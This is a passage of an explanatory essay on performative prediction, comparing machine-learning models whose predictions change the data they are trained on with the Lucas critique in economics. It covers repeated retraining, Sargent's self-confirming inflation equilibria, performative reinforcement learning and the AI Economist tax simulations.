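With μ and ε both at 0.2, a single lender chooses the optimal model, 0.33. Two lenders each choose 0.286, and ten each choose 0.256, close to the stable model's 0.25. Hardt and colleagues show more generally that as the number of firms grows, each firm's power shrinks and the market approaches a stable point. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly.

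A national controller is like a monopolist. A borrower who dislikes one bank's model can try another bank, but people can't choose a different tax authority without moving abroad or hiding income. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a firm's power is limited by how much better its service is than the best alternative, and citizens often have no good alternative to their government. A national policy also changes prices and jobs, so it affects people who never deal with the controller directly. However, a video platform gains power by tailoring its choices to each viewer, while a central bank sets one interest rate for everybody. An AI system that set taxes person by person would have both the platform's ability to tailor its choices and the government's lack of competitors.

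Investigators can estimate a lower limit on power by measuring the effect of a single action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an online experiment in which consistently ranking the top search result lower changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, with 70% of those Google visitors arriving while the site ranks in the top two results. If the average effect is 0.8 × 66%, or about 53%, Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. Economists' estimates of how a surprise interest rate rise changes spending could provide a similar lower limit on a central bank's power.

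### How close is this to the Lucas critique?

Perdomo considers the problem of predicting events that respond to the prediction central to the Lucas critique. Lucas wrote people's behaviour as φ(γ), a function of the policy rule, just as D(θ) is a function of the deployed model. Economists who compared policies while holding φ fixed were in effect calculating the learning term and omitting the steering term.

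In the inflation example from the previous section, the inflation rate corresponds to the deployed model, and the public's expectations correspond to the data it produces. The 5% inflation that the controller ends up with is the stable point, and the zero inflation that it can reach only by committing in advance is the optimal point.

The two frameworks match closely, but they differ in what people react to, whether the theory explains their reactions, and how it treats their expectations.

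Morgenstern and his successors studied a central forecast about the whole economy, and Lucas studied a policy rule that applied to everyone. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and the overall change is the sum of individual reactions. The 1954 fixed-point theorem assumed that a forecaster could predict perfectly if the forecast stayed private. Under that assumption, a published forecast that came true had no error left, so it was both stable and optimal. In machine learning, some error usually remains because outcomes are partly random or the model is too simple, and steering outcomes can reduce it.

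Some versions of the framework assume that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction about that person. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this is doubtful even in a school, because helping one pupil may leave less money for another. The assumption is much worse for an economy, where one household's spending is another's income. The general distribution map allows for such links but doesn't describe them.

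Lucas wanted economists to work out people's responses from their motives. The distribution map describes the response without giving a reason for it, so it can't be wrong about motives, but it also provides little information about models that nobody has deployed. Suppose a forecaster wants to judge the model with θ = 0.33 and has only the original coin data, on which the model's risk is 0.228. If the forecaster also knows that the sensitivity is 0.2, they can work out that deploying the model changes at most 0.2 × 0.33, or 6.7%, of outcomes. Each changed outcome moves the squared error by at most 0.67, so the performative risk can differ from the original risk by at most 0.044 and must be between 0.183 and 0.272.

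This range widens as the new model moves further from the old one, so, like Leeper and Zha's measure of modest interventions, it is useful mainly for small steps. The forecaster also has to know that ε holds for untried models. ε is in effect a policy-invariant parameter, so Lucas's question about whether such parameters stay fixed applies to it too.

Some researchers do derive the distribution map from motives. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, reviews work in which people change their features to get a better decision, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. Perdomo and colleagues simulated borrowers of this kind using real credit data. Suppose that a model adds θ to a borrower's risk score for each unit of a feature x, and that changing x to x′ costs (x′ − x)²/(2ε). The borrower wants to minimise θx′ + (x′ − x)²/(2ε), so the best choice is

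x′ = x − εθ

The sensitivity now has an explanation: it is high when features are cheap to change.

But like economic models built from motives, this approach can reach conclusions that depend heavily on unrealistic assumptions about behaviour. Most of the work Podimata reviews assumes that people know the decision rule and respond to it perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in a standard version of the approach, there may be no stable model if even a small share of people don't respond strategically.

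**Expectations and announced policy.** In Lucas's examples, people act on what they expect the controller to do later. The basic distribution map cannot represent these expectations, because it makes the data depend only on the model in use now. In the engineering school example, a fee of 5 attracts 800 students if they expect the same fee next year, but 860 if the school has announced a rise to 6. A function of the current fee alone therefore cannot describe enrolment.

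Unannounced changes cause similar trouble because the effect of a policy move can depend on earlier surprises, as it does in Leeper and Zha's simulations.

One way around this is to let θ stand for the whole plan, including future fees. But then the school can't observe D(θ) until it has carried out the plan, and if it retrains halfway through, it changes the plan that students were responding to. Economists face less of this problem because assuming rational expectations lets them use the rest of the model to calculate what people expect. Moll quotes Thomas Sargent praising the assumption for removing expectations as free variables "while adding no free parameters", though the assumption may be false.

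The basic framework also assumes that the controller moves first and people react to the model they see. This removes the problem in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, where people build houses before the government decides whether to build levees. So when machine-learning researchers calculate an optimal model, they usually assume that the controller can commit to it and keep that commitment.

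### When the same model produces different data

Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption describes an economy poorly, because past policies have lasting effects through debts, buildings, skills and habits. For example, a 5% interest rate has a different effect on households that borrowed heavily during ten years of 1% rates than on households that have always paid 5%.

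The assumption also leaves out how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change to a navigation app, but loan applicants may need years to learn how a new model works. A controller that can only learn from real data may have to wait impractically long between improvements, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, gave the framework a memory. They replaced the distribution map with a *transition map*, Tr, which gives this period's data from last period's data and the current model:

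d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

In one of their examples, different groups learn about a new model at different speeds, so some people are still reacting to an old one. In another, the population moves a fraction δ of the way towards its eventual response each period:

d(t) = (1 − δ)d(t−1) + δD(θ(t))

Suppose the coin responds this way, with δ = 0.25, and the forecaster deploys the stable model, which forecasts 75%. The chance of heads starts at 70% and rises to 71.3% after one period, 73.8% after five and 74.7% after ten. The forecast is too high throughout the rise and becomes accurate only in the long run.

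With other transition maps, the data may never settle. Brown and colleagues note that the data can alternate between two distributions forever, even if the controller never changes its model. They rule this out by requiring the response to both the current model and the previous data to be weak enough. They then define a stable pair of a model and a population, in which the population has stopped changing and the model is the best fit to it.

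In this setting, an optimal model usually means the one with the lowest loss after the population has settled. This is a questionable goal for economic policy because it ignores what happens before then. Under this definition, a government that cut inflation through a deep recession would count only the low inflation at the end.

More recent work relaxes the assumptions further. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the distribution map change over time, so the population can change for reasons unrelated to the controller. This is much closer to an economy, where a central bank may raise rates just as the price of oil jumps.

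### Policies instead of predictions

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system to choose actions that lead to high rewards over time. At each step, the system acts based on the state of its environment, receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The system's policy determines what it does in each state, so it is a policy rule in the economists' sense. In the standard version, the probabilities of rewards and new states, given the current state and action, stay the same whatever policy the system uses.

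*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the policy. This framework comes closer to Lucas's φ(γ), because people can respond to a whole rule rather than a single action. But the paper doesn't derive their response from what they want.

They give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the system chooses a with probability q, the rewards are 0.5 − εq for a and 0.5 + εq for b. Always choosing b is stable, since both actions then pay 0.5 and nothing is gained by switching. But the average reward is

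0.5 + εq(1 − 2q)

which is highest when q is one-quarter. With ε = 0.2, a then pays 0.45, b pays 0.55, and the average is 0.525. The system has to keep choosing the worse action a quarter of the time, because doing so is what makes the other action pay well. If it gives in to the temptation to choose b every time, the reward for b falls back to 0.5.

The basic version still assumes that the environment responds fully as soon as the policy changes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment move gradually towards a limit that depends on the policy. Until recently, researchers looked mainly for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this goal as suboptimal and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy.

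In Lucas's tax credit example, firms respond to the odds of each policy being chosen, and this reaction was central to his argument. Even the newest versions of performative prediction can leave it out. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a controller that picks a policy at random at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy picked, not to the odds.

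### What the field still lacks

The theory has developed much faster than the evidence. In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To build one, researchers would have to deploy many models on real people and record their responses, which could be very expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead use invented data, or real data with an invented reaction added. These experiments can test whether an algorithm works when people react as assumed, but not how people actually react.

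Researchers have also only begun to measure the uncertainty in their results. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, note that θ often stands for a concrete policy, such as a tax rate, so a policymaker needs to know how precise the estimate is. They worked out confidence regions for policies found by repeated retraining, which is difficult because an error in one round changes the policy, which changes the data for the next round.

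For a model like the coin, if each round on its own would add a variance of σ², the total variance after many rounds is

σ²(1 + ε² + ε⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 0.2 this is only 4% more than σ², but with ε = 0.8 it is nearly three times as much.

Li and colleagues propose estimating how strongly people respond to a policy by trying several slightly different versions at once, such as different prices in different local markets. A government could do this with some local taxes, but a central bank can't easily set a different interest rate in each city. The method also measures uncertainty about the stable policy, but a stable policy may not be a good one. In the inflation example, more data would make the controller's estimate of the 5% inflation policy more precise, although zero inflation would be better.

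## Does retraining on new data solve the problem?

When the data shift under a model, the usual response is to refit it on newer data. In *repeated retraining*, a controller deploys a model, collects the data that appear while it is in use, fits a new model to them, deploys that one, and does it all again. If G(θ) is the best fit to the data in D(θ), the models follow the rule

θ(t+1) = G(θ(t))

The navigation service in the first section retrained each night by announcing what it had measured the night before. Its forecasts converged to the right one when drivers reacted mildly, but alternated between two wrong ones when drivers reacted twice as strongly. For the coin, G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 then deploys 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable model at 0.25.

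### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if people's reactions are weak enough compared with two properties of the loss.

One property is that the loss is *strongly convex* in the parameters, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with at least a certain curvature, γ. Moving the parameters a distance r from the best fit then raises the average loss by at least γr²/2. The other is that the loss is *smooth* in the data. If a data point moves a distance r, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most βr. If

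ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a stable model from any starting point, and there is only one stable model. (The published theorem also limits how fast the slope changes with θ, but the argument below doesn't use that.)

To see why, take two models a distance r apart. Because the sensitivity is ε, the data they produce differ by at most εr, and that difference tilts the bowl by at most βεr. The more steeply the bowl's sides curve up, the less a tilt moves its lowest point, which here moves by at most βεr/γ. Retraining therefore turns two models a distance r apart into two models at most (εβ/γ)r apart. Now suppose εβ/γ is less than 1 and one of the two is the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. Each round multiplies the other model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ, so the other model converges to the stable one.

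For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, and each round multiplies the gap by 0.2. Starting from θ = 0, the forecaster gets within 0.001 of the stable model in four rounds. If each round multiplied the same gap by 0.9, it would take 53 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly people react. In their example the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. When θ is positive, y is positive, so the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens even when ε is tiny because the loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point moves from one end to the other whenever y changes sign. Adding a penalty of γθ²/2 makes the loss strongly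 convex, and retraining then converges if γ is large enough.

Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can tilt the bowl a lot, with much the same effect. The remaining condition fails when people react too strongly, as on the road where R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A sudden jump in people's response is worse, because no finite ε bounds it. For example, on the road with the red warning, where no forecast comes true, retraining alternates between 0.8 and 0.3.

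These examples show that the theorem can't be improved in general, but retraining may still work when one of the theorem's conditions fails. The sensitivity is a worst case over all models, including ones that retraining may never reach.

Smaller steps sometimes help. On the road with R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, a service that starts at 0.8 and measures 0.2 could move halfway and announce 0.5, which is right. Perdomo and colleagues analysed a similar method that makes one small adjustment to reduce the error on each new batch of data. But their guarantee for this method requires an even weaker reaction than their guarantee for full refitting does, so it doesn't cover this road.

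All of this assumes enough data to find the best fit exactly. With limited data, retraining only gets close to the stable model, and the sample size the guarantee requires grows very fast with the number of facts recorded about each person. With ten such facts, halving the error multiplies the required sample by about a thousand.

### Settling in the wrong place

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the coin, this limit is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083.

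The limit can also be too loose to be of any use. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining meets every condition of the theorem and converges to the worst model available. One way to picture it is a city that chooses how much bus service to run, from θ = 0 for none to θ = 1 for a full timetable. Demand is z, and the net benefit of the service is θz − θ²/2. (The loss is minus this amount.) For a given level of demand, the best choice is θ = z. But people arrange their lives around the buses, so demand follows service:

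z = 0.75θ

Suppose that the city starts with a full timetable and adjusts it every year to the previous year's demand.

| Year | Service | Demand | Net benefit the city expected | Actual net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Each cut looks like an improvement when judged on the latest data, but it makes things worse. The city ends up with no buses, no passengers and no benefit, when it could have kept a benefit of 0.25 a year by leaving the timetable alone. With no buses running, the data show no demand, so the decision to run none looks correct.

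In Miller and colleagues' general version, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The stable point, θ = 0, is the best model if ε is below γ/(2β) and the worst if ε is above it. Retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, so when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, it converges to the worst model. The harm grows without limit as the range of θ widens. This one constructed case shows that convergence alone isn't evidence that retraining has worked, though it doesn't show how often retraining goes this badly.

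### A government that re-estimates its Phillips curve

Thomas Sargent studied a government in a similar position in a 1999 book about US inflation. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* works through the model with the same numbers as the inflation example. As before, unemployment is

U = 5 − (π − πᵉ)

and the government wants to keep U² + π² low. This time the government doesn't know about expectations. It believes in a fixed Phillips curve, U = c − π, and estimates the intercept c from data. Small random errors push inflation slightly above or below what the government intended, and other shocks move unemployment. These let it estimate the slope, which it gets right.

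If the government believes the intercept is c, its best choice is to set inflation at π = c/2. People know how it decides, so they expect c/2. The data then scatter around the line U = (5 + c/2) − π, so the government's next estimate of the intercept is 5 + c/2. Suppose it starts with c = 5, the correct intercept when people expect no inflation, and re-estimates c from each round's data.

| Round | Believed intercept | Inflation | Unemployment forecast | Actual unemployment | Loss |
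|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 31.3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75% | 3.75% | 5% | 39.1 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.375% | 4.375% | 5% | 44.1 |
| Eventually | 10 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50 |

The forecasts improve every round while the loss rises. Zero inflation would have given a loss of 25.

The previous inflation example produced the same sequence of inflation rates, but there the public was slow to learn and unemployment fell for a while. Here the public is right from the start and the government is the one learning, so unemployment doesn't fall even temporarily.

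The final row is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the controller's model fits all the data its own policy generates, even though the model may be wrong. When people expect 5% inflation, the true Phillips curve is U = 10 − π. QuantEcon notes that the government is right about everything it observes, and that its only mistake is to assume that expected inflation would stay the same under any rule it followed.

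A quick test wouldn't reveal the mistake. Suppose the government doubts its model and cuts inflation to zero for one quarter without warning. People still expect 5% inflation, so unemployment rises to 10%, as the model predicted. To learn that zero inflation is compatible with 5% unemployment, the government would have to keep inflation at zero until people expected it.

QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* points out that the Lucas critique loses some of its force here. Lucas warned that governments would be disappointed when they relied on fitted relationships. This government is never disappointed by the one it relies on, because it has stopped changing its policy, but it has also lost the forecast errors that might have helped it notice a problem.

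### The same data, fitted the other way round

The government could instead predict inflation from unemployment. This looks like a technical detail, and economists have long fitted Phillips curves in both directions.

In QuantEcon's example, the random shocks to unemployment are as large as the errors in controlling inflation, so half of the variation in unemployment has nothing to do with inflation. As a result, when unemployment is one point lower than usual, inflation is on average only half a point higher. The government concludes that raising inflation by half a point lowers unemployment by a full point, when it really lowers it by half a point.

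Because the trade-off looks favorable, the system chooses higher inflation. Its estimate becomes U = 25 − 2π, which makes 10% inflation its best choice. Unemployment is then 5%, so the data confirm the estimate, and the loss is 125.

In this version, better control makes the result worse. If the government halves its typical error in controlling inflation, even less of the variation in unemployment comes from inflation. The government then comes to believe that one point of inflation lowers unemployment by five points, and it settles at 25% inflation. McLeay and Tenreyro's central bank similarly could not see the Phillips curve in its data because it controlled the economy well.

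### Is this the same as performative stability?

If the model's parameters θ are the government's beliefs, and D(θ) is the data that appear when the government acts on them, then a self-confirming equilibrium is a performatively stable point. The convergence argument also carries over. In the first version, each round halves the distance between the believed intercept and 10.

In performative prediction, a single loss measures both how well a model fits the data and how good it is to deploy. The government in Sargent's model uses two separate losses, choosing its beliefs to minimise squared forecast errors and its policy to minimise U² + π².

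Judged by forecast errors, the belief U = 10 − π is performatively optimal as well as stable, because its only errors come from random shocks to unemployment, which no policy can remove. Even a perfect method for finding the model with the lowest performative risk would therefore return the same belief, and the country would still have 5% inflation. The earlier comparison, in which 5% is the stable point and zero the optimal one, holds only if the loss is U² + π² itself. A controller meant to improve the economy has to minimize the economic loss directly, because minimizing forecast error isn't enough even when the forecasts account for their own effects.

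### Escaping by forgetting

Sargent's government can also escape the trap by accident. In QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, the government predicts unemployment with a richer regression that includes current inflation and the last two periods' inflation and unemployment. Each period it re-estimates the regression and makes a long-term plan as if the latest estimates would hold forever.

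If all past data get equal weight, inflation stays close to 5% in a simulation of 1,000 periods. If each observation instead counts 97.5% as much as the one after it, so that its weight halves in about 27 periods, inflation starts near 5%, falls almost to zero, stays there for a long time, drifts back up and then falls again. In the simulated run, it averages 1.41% and is below 2% in 77% of periods.

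The comparison exaggerates the effect of forgetting because the two governments start with different amounts of evidence. The one that weights all data equally starts as if it had seen 5,000 periods at 5% inflation, while the one that discounts older data starts as if it had seen only 300. QuantEcon notes that even a government with equal weights is prone to such escapes if it holds its initial beliefs less firmly.

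Small shocks are enough to cause the escapes. While inflation stays at 5%, people's expectations stay there too, so the data don't show what happens when expectations change. Sargent and Söderström (2000), in *The conquest of American inflation*, call this an "experimentation trap". A forgetful government relies on a small amount of recent data, so its estimates keep fluctuating. Sooner or later a run of small shocks makes inflation look less effective at reducing unemployment, and the government lowers inflation a little.

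People expect the lower inflation, so unemployment doesn't rise. With this new data, the government estimates an even weaker trade-off and cuts inflation again. In the self-confirming equilibrium, the regression's coefficients on current and past inflation add up to −1, so the regression implies that a lasting extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by a point. During an escape, the sum rises towards its true value of zero. A government that cares about the future then sees little reason to have any inflation.

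Once inflation has settled near zero, expectations are steady again, and the only variation left comes from small surprises. These surprises reveal the short-run trade-off, while the government gradually gives less weight to the evidence from the escape. It starts to use the trade-off again, and inflation climbs back towards 5%.

### Did this happen in the United States?

Sargent used the model to explain how US inflation rose in the 1970s and fell under Paul Volcker. In his account, officials never stopped using the method Lucas had criticised. They kept re-estimating the Phillips curve and cut inflation because the estimated trade-off between inflation and unemployment had worsened. The more common account is that economists discovered the trade-off was temporary and eventually persuaded the Federal Reserve.

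The evidence for this is mixed. Sargent and Söderström report that the model fits actual inflation badly, and that even its better version predicts too little inflation for about 15 years from 1973. They think this supports the story, because the predictions are the inflation rates the method would have recommended, and by the late 1970s those rates were lower. But if the Federal Reserve ignored the recommendations for years, the method can't fully explain what it did. Sargent, Williams and Zha (2006), in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, estimated a later version, in which shocks in the 1970s led officials to misjudge the trade-off. By the early 1980s, the estimated beliefs had changed enough to account for Volcker's disinflation. This makes the story more credible, though officials could have changed their beliefs in the same way after reading Friedman and Phelps.

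Sargent and Söderström warn against treating the escapes as a recommendation, and they write of their own explanation, "we hope that it is the wrong story." Their simulations also contain periods that resemble the 1970s under Fed chair Arthur Burns, and the forces that bring inflation down by chance later raise it again.

### Low inflation as a misleading teacher

In 2025 Sargent and Noah Williams applied the same ideas to the Federal Reserve's slow response to the inflation that followed the pandemic. In their model, which QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* explains and partly replicates, an artificial Fed predicts inflation from its previous value and from how far output is above normal. Every quarter it re-estimates this relationship, giving less weight to older data, and then chooses an interest rate.

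By 2019 this Fed had concluded from the data that inflation shocks fade quickly and that slowing the economy does little to reduce inflation. Both beliefs were reasons to wait before raising rates. The real Fed also thought at the time that the economy had more spare capacity than it did. In QuantEcon's replication, an artificial Fed that had kept its beliefs from 2000 would have raised rates well above 4% before the actual Fed raised them at all.

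The replication's recommended rate has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate since 1991, but this is partly built in, because each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and includes a penalty for moving away from it. Like the paper, the replication switches off learning in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic data were so extreme. The artificial Fed therefore doesn't learn from the first year of the surge, which is partly why it is slow.

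Firm policy may itself have produced these beliefs. Sargent and Williams proved, in a standard model of the economy, that a central bank which responds more strongly to inflation makes inflation look less persistent and, under some further conditions, makes the Phillips curve look flatter. In QuantEcon's version, measured persistence falls from nearly 1 to about one-half as the bank goes from raising interest rates by about 1 point for each point of inflation to raising them by 3. Decades of firm policy would therefore have produced data in which inflation seemed to go away by itself. The beliefs fitted the data as long as policy stayed firm, but they were wrong about what would happen if it relaxed.

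Some evidence from outside the model fits this account. Doh and Vasiljevic (2026), in *Inflation Persistence as an Outcome of Monetary Policy*, report that in 2017–19 investors expected interest rates to rise by 1.9 points for each point of expected inflation. In 2020–22 they expected only 1.1 points. The paper cites other research that links weaker expected responses to more persistent inflation. However, Sargent and Williams acknowledge rival explanations for the episode, including government spending. There is also only one such episode to study.

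### Searching for the optimum

To find the performative optimum, a controller has to learn how the data would change under models it isn't using. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

The simplest way to find the optimum is to deploy slightly different models and compare the resulting losses. For the coin, the model with θ = 0.2 has a performative risk of 0.194, and the one with θ = 0.3 has a risk of 0.184. The forecaster can therefore tell that a higher θ is better without knowing why the coin reacts. Repeating the comparison leads step by step to the optimum at θ = 0.33.

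This needs a lot of data. If the two differ by only 0.01, the forecaster must toss the coin about 3,900 times under each model before the difference is twice its standard error. A lender with thousands of customers could manage this in a month, but a country would need far longer because it has only one inflation rate and one unemployment rate each quarter.

It also needs a performative risk without false bottoms, where every small step makes things worse but a better model lies further away. Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex, and so has no false bottoms, if two conditions hold. The first is that ε is at most γ/2β, which is half the limit for retraining. The second is, roughly, that a model halfway between two others produces data no harder to predict than an equal mix of the data from those two. In some cases the risk is convex however strong the reaction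 is, as when an election forecast shifts the margin of victory in proportion to the forecast's parameters and the loss is squared error. Even when the risk is convex, they note, methods that only compare losses are usually slow.

**Bandit methods** are named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") while learning which pays best. The controller keeps a range of possible losses for each model. It deploys a model that might be the best, uses the results to narrow the ranges, and discards any model whose lowest possible loss is higher than a loss the controller has already achieved. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be written as a bandit problem, though this loses much of its special structure.

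That structure can save many trials. Suppose the forecaster knows that the coin's sensitivity is 0.2 and deploys the stable model, θ = 0.25. As in the previous section, the data and the sensitivity together limit every other model's risk. With enough tosses, this one deployment rules out every θ below 0.18 or above 0.42. But if the assumed sensitivity is lower than the true one, the forecaster may discard the best model without ever trying it.

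Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map, which describes how the data change with the model, and then calculating the best model as if the estimate were correct. For the coin, two deployments are enough in principle. Heads come up 70% of the time with θ = 0 and 75% with θ = 0.25, so the chance of heads rises by 0.2 for each unit of θ, and the optimum is 0.33. They proved that this method needs much less data than general trial-and-error methods when changing the model's parameters only shifts the data, in proportion to the change.

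But the forecaster has to assume the right form for the reaction. If the chance of heads stopped rising at 75%, the model with θ = 0.33 would have a risk of 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Even with 1,000 tosses under each of the two models, a typical sampling error in the estimated optimum cancels about three-quarters of the true optimum's improvement over the stable model. This approach is the closest to what economists do, and it has the weakness Lucas found in their models, because a reaction measured under two policies may not hold under a third.

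### When each trial is a national policy

All these methods assume that the controller can learn what a policy does from a trial. When effects are slow, a short trial may mislead it. Suppose that Sargent's government, stuck at 5% inflation, tries 4% and then 6%, and measures the loss it really cares about. At first people still expect 5%, so unemployment is 6% in the first trial and 4% in the second. The loss is 52 in both, compared with 50 at present, which suggests that 5% is best. If the government kept each policy until people had come to expect it, the loss would be 41 at 4% inflation and 61 at 6%, showing that lower inflation is better.

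Going straight to zero is a more informative but expensive trial. Suppose people close half the gap between their expectations and actual inflation each year.

| Year at zero inflation | Unemployment | Loss | Total extra loss so far, compared with staying at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 56 | 56 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 39 | 45 |
| 4 | 5.6% | 32 | 27 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 28 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.2% | 27 | −18 |

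The policy's gains outweigh its earlier losses only in the sixth year. A government that reviewed it after two years would see high unemployment and a higher loss in both years, and would probably abandon a policy that was working.

Announcing the policy could speed this up if people believed the announcement. Calling the policy a trial would undermine the announcement, because people would respond to it as temporary.

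The number of trials is a further problem. A controller with ten settings that tests each one slightly higher and slightly lower needs twenty trials before it can take its first step toward better settings. If each trial takes two years, that is forty years. The controller could save time by randomly changing all ten settings at once, but then each comparison is noisier and it needs more steps. Meanwhile, oil prices and technology change, and debts left over from one trial affect the next.

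Regional trials would save time, but they would miss effects that only appear nationally, such as a change in the exchange rate. A controller could also experiment on a simulated population, which would be inexpensive and harm nobody. But it would find the best policy for the simulated people's reactions, which might differ from those of real people.

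## What happened when AI systems were used to design economic policy?

Researchers who apply AI to economic policy have mostly experimented on simulated people. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which sets income taxes in a small artificial economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, write that their approach "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its simulated workers change their behaviour when taxes change.

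### Learning on two levels

Suppose a worker earns one coin an hour, pays a share t of it in tax, and works h hours. If the effort feels as bad as losing h²/2 coins, the worker does best by choosing h = 1 − t. With a 20% tax, the worker puts in 0.8 hours and the government collects 0.16 coins.

A planner that treats the 0.8 hours as fixed will predict revenue of 0.8t, so it will raise the tax to 100%. Nobody works at that rate, and the government collects nothing. Retraining doesn't help, because once nobody works, the planner will predict that every tax rate raises nothing. A planner that accounts for how hours depend on the tax will maximise t(1 − t), so it will choose 50% and collect 0.25 coins.

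*Two-level reinforcement learning* finds such responses by trial and error when no formula gives them. On the lower level, each simulated worker learns the behaviour that leaves it best off after tax. On the upper level, the planner learns which taxes give the best result for society when workers behave that way. Learning both at once is unstable because each side keeps changing the other's problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore start with highly random taxes, so that workers, who can see the current rates, learn what to do under many different ones. The planner begins to optimise only after this stage, so the results of trying a new rate include workers' responses to it. In the example above, accounting for those responses leads the planner to 50% instead of 100%.

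This addresses the central step in Lucas's argument, because the workers learn new decision rules when the policy changes. But the researchers still have to specify the workers' preferences and abilities, as they would in a DSGE model. By the end of training, the workers have also learned from about a billion samples of experience, far more practice than real people get, so the planner learns from how experts respond in the long run. People who face a new tax for the first time may respond quite differently, as Moll's argument about unfamiliar situations suggests.

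### Taxes in an economy of wood and stone

The AI Economist's main test takes place on a grid where four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. A run lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The workers share the revenue equally. The planner can't see how skilled each worker is, and everybody faces the same rates.

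In some runs, the planner maximises equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. With only two workers, the product is twice what the poorer one has. If they have 30 and 10 coins, the score is 20. A tax that leaves them with 24 and 12 raises the score to 24, even though the total falls by four coins. In other runs, the planner maximises the workers' total wellbeing, with more weight on those who earn less.

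Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no tax at all, with US federal tax rates, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For each income level, the formula gives the tax rate on an extra coin as

(1 − G)/(1 − G + αe)

G is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people above that income, and α describes how incomes are distributed around it. The *elasticity*, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%.

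In a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same taxes as the formula, which suggests the method works. In the wood-and-stone economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 8% on weighted wellbeing and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Zheng and colleagues gave the formula whichever elasticity worked best, so the comparison was fair to it. However, most of the gain in wellbeing had disappeared with ten workers, which is still a tiny economy.

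The choice of elasticity illustrates Lucas's point. An economist who estimated it from the workers' incomes and taxes would get about 0.87, but the formula worked best with an elasticity of about 3. If G is 0.3 and α is 2, the first value gives a tax rate of 29% and the second gives 10%. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the elasticities to trade. When the planner taxes the best builder more heavily, the builder buys less wood and stone, so poorer workers earn less even though their own tax rates haven't changed. The formula omits such effects between workers.

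On average, the planner set its highest tax rates on middle incomes and its lowest on the brackets just below and above them. Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules.

The workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins every year pays 80 coins in tax over two years, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 50. High earners in the simulation learned to shift their income between years like this, although nobody had programmed them to. The planner's tax policy still outperformed the alternatives. But the simulation didn't let workers hide income, move abroad or vote the planner out.

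### Four people and a five-minute game

All of these results came from simulation. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax on people. The participants were Americans recruited online, who played in groups of four. Each group played four five-minute rounds, each under a different tax system. Players kept part of their in-game earnings and received about $11 on average for half an hour.

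The researchers had to simplify the game. They removed trading because they found no trading screen that people could use easily. They made walking and gathering free, and raised the cost of building to compensate. They replaced the planner that adjusted taxes every year with one fixed schedule from the simulations, which had high rates on middle incomes. Because people produced less than the simulated workers, the researchers also lowered each tax bracket's starting income to a third of its original level.

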